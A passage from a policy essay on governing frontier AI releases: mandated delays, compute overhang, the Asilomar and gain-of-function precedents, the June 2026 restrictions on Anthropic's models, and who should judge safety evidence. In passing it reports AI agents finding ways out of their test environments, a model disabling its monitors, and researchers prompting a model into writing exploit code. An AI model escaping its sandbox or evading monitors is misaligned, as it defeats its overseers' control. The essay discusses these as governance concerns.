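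The case for delay also needs evidence that the work done during it reduces risk. A legislator who requires a three-month wait is in effect relying on a figure like the invented 50%. That figure could be easier to establish than the safety of a particular model, because it is an average. Researchers could plant faults in many models, give a separate team three months to make them safer, and count how many faults remained. Planted faults might be easier to repair than natural ones, so a good result might overstate how much the work reduces risk.

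The remaining risk also has to be tolerable. If nobody knows how to repair a fault, a fixed wait only postpones the danger. The company then has to keep the model out of use or restrict it until someone finds a remedy, a requirement based on evidence.

A scheduled delay complements testing when it gives testers time to do better work. Apollo, for example, had only three days with Astra. In the invented example, if extra weeks turned the weak test into the strong one, the share of dangerous models in use would fall from 8% to 2.4%, even if no model were repaired. This is probably the best argument for a short compulsory wait, provided that outside testers get access on the first day and officials can extend the wait if the results are bad. Anthropic's 14-day period might help testers, but it is too short to replace testing, since two weeks is little time to repair a fault in a model's aims.

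A schedule does neither if staff move to other projects until the date arrives. It also fails if the delay doesn't affect the main danger, for instance because thieves already have a copy of the model.

### Whether paused companies would leap ahead

A long pause might make progress more dangerous afterward. Suppose the computing power available for a company's largest training run doubles every year, and a law forbids runs larger than its last one for two years. On the day the law expires, the company could train a model with four times as much computing power as before. Without the pause, researchers could have studied models of intermediate size. Any repairs they made during the pause would have been to smaller models and might not work on the new one.

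A computing overhang is the gap between what companies could train and what they are allowed to train. The AI Futures Project compares the unused computing power to "dry tinder". It worries most about international agreements, which could last for years and then collapse, and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard. Carlsmith describes a version in which countries build their approved data centres where rivals could attack them if cooperation broke down. This might deter countries from suddenly restarting development, but a false alarm could start a war.

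AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) argues that a leap will happen only if the limit ends suddenly or companies find a way round it, and only if progress can then catch up with where it would have been. Full catch-up is doubtful because companies learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one. Better models also bring in money for research and help with the research itself. A company that missed two years of this would probably gain less from its fourfold increase than one that had kept going.

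*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), a second post from the research group AI Impacts, looked for past leaps in several hundred graphs of technical progress. The closest case was the land speed record, where significant progress stopped in 1939 because of the war. Jet engines improved in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. After a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend.

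The post suggests that such leaps are rare because governments seldom lift a restriction completely, investors and skilled staff leave a restricted industry, and suppliers improve their products more slowly after losing a major customer. Its search is fairly weak evidence about AI because it found hardly any cases where an outside event stopped a technology while that technology's main input kept improving.

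The last two reasons also depend on the pause shrinking the industry. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve 70% of computing power for customers, companies would keep earning money and buying chips. If the law ended suddenly, they could move those chips to training at once. Westover's six-month lag carries less of this risk, because companies could keep training larger models throughout.

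A pause of weeks can't build up much of an overhang. If computing power doubles every year, six weeks adds only about 8%. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that very large data centres usually take several years to build, and puts the lead time for Meta's Hyperion site at four to five years. A company therefore can't add much computing power during a short pause beyond what it has already ordered. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, found in April that frontier companies feared they had bought too little computing power, so a paused company may have little to spare and would probably use its chips to serve customers.

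The main concern is a pause of several years that ends all at once, because data centres would keep opening throughout. AI Impacts recommends a gradually rising limit, or audits of training runs, over a limit that expires. In the invented example, the law could let the largest run double every six months after the two-year pause, while the available computing power kept doubling every year. Companies would then need another two years to catch up with the available computing power, and researchers could test each larger model along the way.

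### The recombinant-DNA moratorium of 1974–75

Biologists have tried delay before. In 1973 they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that they might create a dangerous microbe by accident. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, recommended a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments in 1974. The committee also recommended ways to use the time: a government advisory committee to draft guidelines and an international conference.

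The conference met at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975, about seven months after the committee published its appeal. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, including 21 from the news media. Scientists held unscheduled workshops there to design safer bacteria and safer vectors, which are the small pieces of DNA or viruses that carry foreign genes into a cell. On the last day, participants voted on the recommendations by a show of hands, and an overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume under suitable safeguards.

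The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment. Minimal-risk work needed ordinary precautions, such as laboratory coats and a ban on eating. High-risk work needed air locks, showers, treated waste, and bacteria and vectors that could grow only in the laboratory. Scientists were to defer some experiments, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous organisms. The participants wanted the rules to be strictest at first and to change as people learned more about the risks.

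The main advance was realising that scientists could build bacteria and vectors that would barely multiply outside the laboratory. According to the statement, these would make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", although scientists were still developing them. But the participants did not find out whether the new organisms were dangerous. They knew little about how laboratory bacteria survived in nature, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder that survival.

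So the moratorium ended without proof that the research was safe. A set of barriers replaced it, which would reduce the danger whichever organisms turned out to be harmful. A delay can partly stand in for evidence when it is used for this kind of work. Scientists still needed some evidence, because they had to test a weakened strain rigorously before relying on it as a barrier, but that was much easier to get than evidence about every new organism.

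AI Impacts notes that the rules on recombinant DNA have loosened since 1975 but remain stricter than before the moratorium. It describes the moratorium as a ban on all recombinant DNA experiments, but according to the conference's statement, it covered only "certain aspects" of the research. Either way, graded rules replaced the moratorium when it ended, so laboratories could not resume everything at once.

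AI companies would find this hard to copy. Homeland Security Newswire points out that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do, and recombinant DNA had no practical application in 1975. Containment was also easier, because a weakened bacterium can't search for a way out of the laboratory, whereas OpenAI's agents found several ways out of their test environments.

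### The gain-of-function funding pause of 2014–17

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011 two teams made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which prompted fears of a laboratory-made pandemic. Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012, but extended it to a year because the arguments over safety and oversight took longer than they expected.

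In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause had no end date and would last while the government wrote a new policy. It affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten.

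The government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. The consultants had too little data on laboratory accidents to calculate the absolute chance of a pandemic, so they mostly compared the modified viruses with natural ones. In 2016 a federal advisory board concluded that only a small part of this research was risky enough to need extra oversight. Officials therefore learned which experiments deserved the most attention, but not how likely those experiments were to cause a disaster.

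The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such experiments before funding them. Reviewers would consider whether the expected benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. Nobody had shown that the research as a whole was safe. The delay complemented evidence more than it replaced it, because it gave the government time to set up a way of judging individual proposals.

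The framework covered only research that the department funded, and its committee reviewed a handful of projects in the following years. In 2023 the advisory board recommended widening the framework. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. Three years had been long enough to create a review procedure, but too many dangerous experiments still fell outside it.

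## Who decides whether the evidence is good enough

Any rule that makes an AI company prove its model safe will depend on who judges the proof, just as the gain-of-function framework depended on the committee that applied it. In 2026 the company itself usually judged it. The US government took over for a few weeks in June, without publishing what a company had to show.

### What a judge needs

The body that judges the evidence needs enough expertise to find flaws in an argument written by people who know the model better than it does. It also needs access to the model and to records of how the company trained and tested it. It is independent if its income and its staff's careers don't depend on the verdict, and if no politician can dictate the verdict. If it publishes its criteria, developers know what to prepare and outsiders can check whether it treats companies alike. It also needs the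 power to refuse approval, because a company can ignore advice.

A judge with only some of these can give false comfort. Boeing's designees had expertise and access, but their employer wanted the aircraft approved. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing group in the US Commerce Department, has unusually good access. According to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing agreements with it. But the agreements are voluntary, and a bad result doesn't oblige a company to hold a model back.

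The five requirements also conflict. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, or used to, so a judge that hires for expertise gives up some independence. And once a judge can refuse approval, companies and politicians have more reason to try to influence it.

### The release restrictions of June 2026

President Trump had planned to sign a broad order on AI security on 21 May. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump postponed the signing because he disliked "certain aspects" of the order, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the technology industry.

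He signed a narrower version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or permit (section 3(c)). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted how much official machinery it set up. Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme, so it did not yet exist when the first dispute began ten days after the signing.

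On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger filters. On 12 June a government directive barred every foreign national from using either version. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

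Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The concern, it later emerged, was that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same code, including its small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is right, the government withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people over an ability that anyone could get from other models.

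Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. He announced this approval four weeks after an order that disclaimed any power to license.

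On 26 June, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it would first offer its new models only to a small group of partners. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol, the strongest model, had not crossed the company's critical threshold for hacking. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI shared customers' names and officials gave feedback. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". But it had just seen the government switch off a competitor's best product, and few companies would have felt free to refuse after that.

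### Licensing without stated requirements

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who opposes licensing, had predicted that the voluntary programme would work as compulsory approval. In *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in late June, he argued that this had happened. He thought one major problem was that nobody, including the officials granting licences, knew what a company had to do to get one. The post carries a disclaimer that none of it represents OpenAI's views, which suggests he has a connection with OpenAI, a company affected by the restrictions.

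Ball agreed that the administration was right to worry about catastrophic risks, but he doubted its expertise. The administration had hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, then fired him within days, and the remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the spring. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong, so the government did have some technical advice.

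Ball also thinks delay does more harm than it seems to. Companies recover a large part of a frontier model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week matters. Developers also learn how to adjust safeguards by watching how people use a model, which they can't do while it is off the market. And he fears that only the government and a few approved firms would have the best AI.

He expected officials to refuse every general release until they had a safety standard, but Fable 5 was back within days of his post, and OpenAI's restricted release lasted about two weeks. Still, the government explained its approvals no better than its refusals, which supports his main complaint. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick's letter cited the company's pledge to deter and address security risks and its agreement to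 work on "protocols and standards" for future models. Another company could not tell from this what it would have to do to get approval.

Unstated requirements also make it hard to rule out favouritism. When the order arrived, Anthropic was suing the Pentagon for labelling it a supply-chain risk after contract negotiations failed. No evidence has emerged that the dispute influenced the Commerce Department's decision, but there were no published criteria to check it against.

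The administration finished its testing framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said his agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

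There is a fair case for keeping some of this secret, because a published hacking test would help companies train their models to pass it and might give attackers ideas. But De Mooy (2026), a policy consultant, points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have long stated which products need review, for instance by encryption key length, while the government's methods of assessing them stayed classified. She accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but thinks a review needs published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and someone accountable for them to count as governance rather than officials' discretion.

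### What existing laws require

The European Union has the strongest law in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code set out in advance how much risk they would accept, then normally send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

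Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, unless the Commission acts, a company can sell a model without waiting for the AI Office to accept its report. The Commission can therefore recall models, but it doesn't certify them before they go on sale.

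American state laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new model by the time it is released, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. No official has to read a model's report before the model goes on sale. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

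New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though the developer would still have made the first judgement about that risk. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. Illinois's law goes further than disclosure by bringing in auditors. The public could learn from their reports that a company is ignoring its own safety plan, but an audit doesn't by itself keep a model off the market.

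Two other Californian measures concern the auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and a developer could have used it as a defence in lawsuits over injuries the model caused. This comes closest to approval by an outside body, though uncertified models could still have been sold. However, a lenient certifier would have given companies a legal defence they had not earned. AB 1405 addresses who may call themselves an AI auditor by requiring auditors to enrol with the state, and it gives people a way to report misconduct.

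On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Nobody can enforce them directly. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that such promises can gradually change what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign. A victim's lawyer might therefore one day use the accord as evidence that a company was careless.

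None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The closest equivalent to a licence in 2026 came from export-control powers, and lawyers still dispute whether those powers cover access to a model over the internet.

### Who could do the job

Four kinds of judge have serious support. The table compares them with the government's improvised role in June.

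| | Expertise | Access | Independence | Published criteria | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US government, June 2026** | Some, with few specialists | Agreed with each company | From the companies, but not from the president | None | Used, on disputed legal grounds |
| **New federal agency** | It would have to recruit | Required by law | Depends on the statute and the president | Required by law | Yes |
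| **Industry-funded standards body** | Probably strong | By consent at first | Outside majority on the board, company money | Promised | None at first |
| **Licensed private auditors** | Good, but few such firms exist | By contract or law | Weak if the developer picks and pays them | Set by whoever licenses them | Only if the law attaches one to their verdict |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Strong | Best in principle | The company can end the arrangement | None in common | None |

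A federal agency, which Amodei proposed in June, could have all five, but its weak point is independence. Trump has already dismissed members of commissions that Congress designed to be independent of the president, including the Federal Trade Commission, so a future AI agency might have to take orders from the White House. Gadinis therefore prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator the president controls (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). The administration doesn't want such an agency either. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

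In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. According to TechCentral, AI companies would pay for the body and the government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold most seats on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The body would test frontier models for hacking, biological threats and deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States, wherever its developer was based. Start-ups and university systems would be exempt.

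The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea within a day. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had at first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which also gives the body's reported name.

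The comparison with FINRA leaves out its legal backing. American law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to join, so expulsion can end a career, and a federal commission supervises FINRA's rules. A voluntary AI body would have neither required membership nor federal supervision. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, as saying that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He also warns that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while letting governments appear to be acting.

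Hassabis would make the tests compulsory only as a second step. This order makes sense if the tests need a year of trials before anyone should rely on them. The 30 days is also ten times as long as Apollo had with Astra. But the second step requires a law, and companies that already enjoyed the prestige of passing would have little reason to lobby for one. Congress might also think the problem was solved.

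If the body had existed before the trouble in June, Fable 5 would have gone through published tests before release, and engineers could have handled Amazon's discovery as a routine repair. But the government would still have had its export controls. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the June order "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company that became inconvenient. TechCentral adds that countries in Africa and elsewhere would have no seat on a board that decided which models reached them.

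Private auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they inspect usually pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. An AI company could likewise choose an auditor it expects to be lenient.

There is good evidence on how to fix this. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had someone else recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report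 falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The result may not carry over fully to AI, because a judgement about a model's aims is harder to recheck than a smokestack's emissions, and two evaluators may honestly disagree about Astra. Random assignment also requires a decent number of competent firms, and AI evaluation has only a handful. Even so, a regulator could assign METR, Apollo or Irregular to a developer and pay them from an industry levy, without needing to know anything new about AI.

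### What embedded evaluators have been able to see

In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's, and OpenAI pledged to match it. This should be the best way to fix weak access. An outsider who is given a finished model for three days sees what the company has chosen to show, while an evaluator working inside the company can read the logs, overhear employees' concerns and ask why a test was dropped.

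If thezvi is right that the need to protect trade secrets has limited what evaluators can see, the companies have only partly kept the promise. He is an outside commentator and gives no count of what evaluators asked for and didn't get. A published list of requests granted and refused would show how much access evaluators were denied.

The known facts about OpenAI fit his description. Apollo's November agreement is valuable, but it is limited to four claims about OpenAI's models. METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they found, though an engineer on the right team could have checked them.

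Trade secrets are a real obstacle, but banks manage a similar one. Government examiners work inside the largest American banks, see customers' accounts and the banks' trading positions, and face prosecution if they leak this information. An AI evaluator who might later join a rival is harder to trust, so the companies could reasonably ask for a waiting period before the evaluator takes such a job. Removing names and a few key technical details from documents might reduce much of the remaining risk of leaks.

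Even with full access, evaluators would have no veto. If they find something alarming, they can tell the company's leaders, and they can tell the public if their contract allows it. These warnings work as long as the company fears the publicity. Evaluators who want their contract renewed also have a reason to soften their reports, and after a year of sharing an office with the company's staff, they may do so without noticing.

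### The capture argument

Economists say that an industry has captured a regulator when the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that this is the normal result. A firm may gain or lose billions from one decision, so it will spend heavily to influence that decision. Each member of the public has little at stake in most decisions and doesn't follow them. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials hear mainly from the companies, depend on them for information, and may hope to work for them.

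All of these conditions are unusually strong in AI. The companies employ most of the experts, can pay them far more than a government can, and hold nearly all the evidence. They are also designing the body that may judge them. If the calls Mitchell mentions did lead Trump to narrow his order in May, they influenced that body's powers before it existed.

Capture can take two forms, which call for different remedies. In one, the judge is lenient with everyone, and the public bears the risk. In the other, established companies get rules that keep competitors out, as Le Pogam fears. Stigler was mostly concerned with the second. A standards body funded by the leading companies could produce both, by setting a test that its founders pass easily and a newcomer can't afford.

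Politicians can capture a regulator too. The critics in Roytburg and Nolan's article warn that an informal system lets the government decide which companies reach the market and leaves those it keeps out with no legal recourse. An official could use it to punish a company for a lawsuit. This danger grows with the power of whoever judges the evidence. Making it easy to refuse approval, the usual protection against lenient officials, makes the danger worse.

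One reply is that doing without an outside judge doesn't avoid industry capture, because a company that assesses its own model is already the industry judging itself. Even a fairly captured regulator might occasionally refuse approval, and it would have to give its reasons to someone.

Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, has also argued with David Moss that people diagnose regulatory capture too readily. They say that capture is a matter of degree and that good design can reduce it. The FDA depends on drug companies' fees but still rejects some of their drugs. Auditors in Gujarat changed their behaviour when different people chose and paid them. Several regulators are also harder to capture than one. The European Commission answers to different politicians from those who oversee American regulators, so an American company that had captured its own regulator would still have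 to explain a bad report to the Commission.

These replies seem strong enough to reject the claim that capture makes outside judges useless, but they don't show that a captured judge is harmless. A weak verdict from an official body can be worse than none if it makes customers and legislators less careful.

### Bending a judgement and bending a date

Under an evidence test, a company can press for leniency over which tests count, how long they should run, what score is enough and whether an odd result was a fluke. Its arguments are often reasonable, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a regulator was persuaded or gave in to pressure. The same arguments recur with every model. Suppose a regulator reviews 12 models a year, and each time there is a 5% chance that pressure gets a bad model approved. The chance of at least one such mistake would be about 46% in a year and about 95% over five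 years.

A fixed date leaves much less to argue about. If the law requires a six-month wait, an official who lets a company start after four months has clearly broken the law. People could still dispute matters such as what counts as AI research, but these are narrower questions than whether a model has harmful aims. The commerce secretary could not have used a waiting period to take one company's product off the market on a Friday evening.

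Lobbyists would concentrate on the legislature instead. One success there would affect every model, so if they got a six-month pause cut to two weeks, the whole industry would speed up. But that would take a public vote, where opponents could see the change, whereas a regulator can relax its standards over several years without outsiders noticing.

The date is hard to corrupt partly because it does so little. Unlike an honest judge, it can't stop a model that has disabled its monitors. The right amount of discretion therefore depends on how good the judge is likely to be. Given the levels of expertise and secrecy that Ball and De Mooy describe in Washington, a narrow rule looks safer for now. A judge with random assignments, published reasons and enough specialists would justify a wider one.

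Legislators can also allow an agency to lengthen a minimum wait but never shorten it, roughly as Amodei's fourth principle does. If the industry captured such an agency, the agency could do no worse than leave the minimum in place. A hostile president could still abuse the power to extend the wait, so a company would need a quick appeal to a court.
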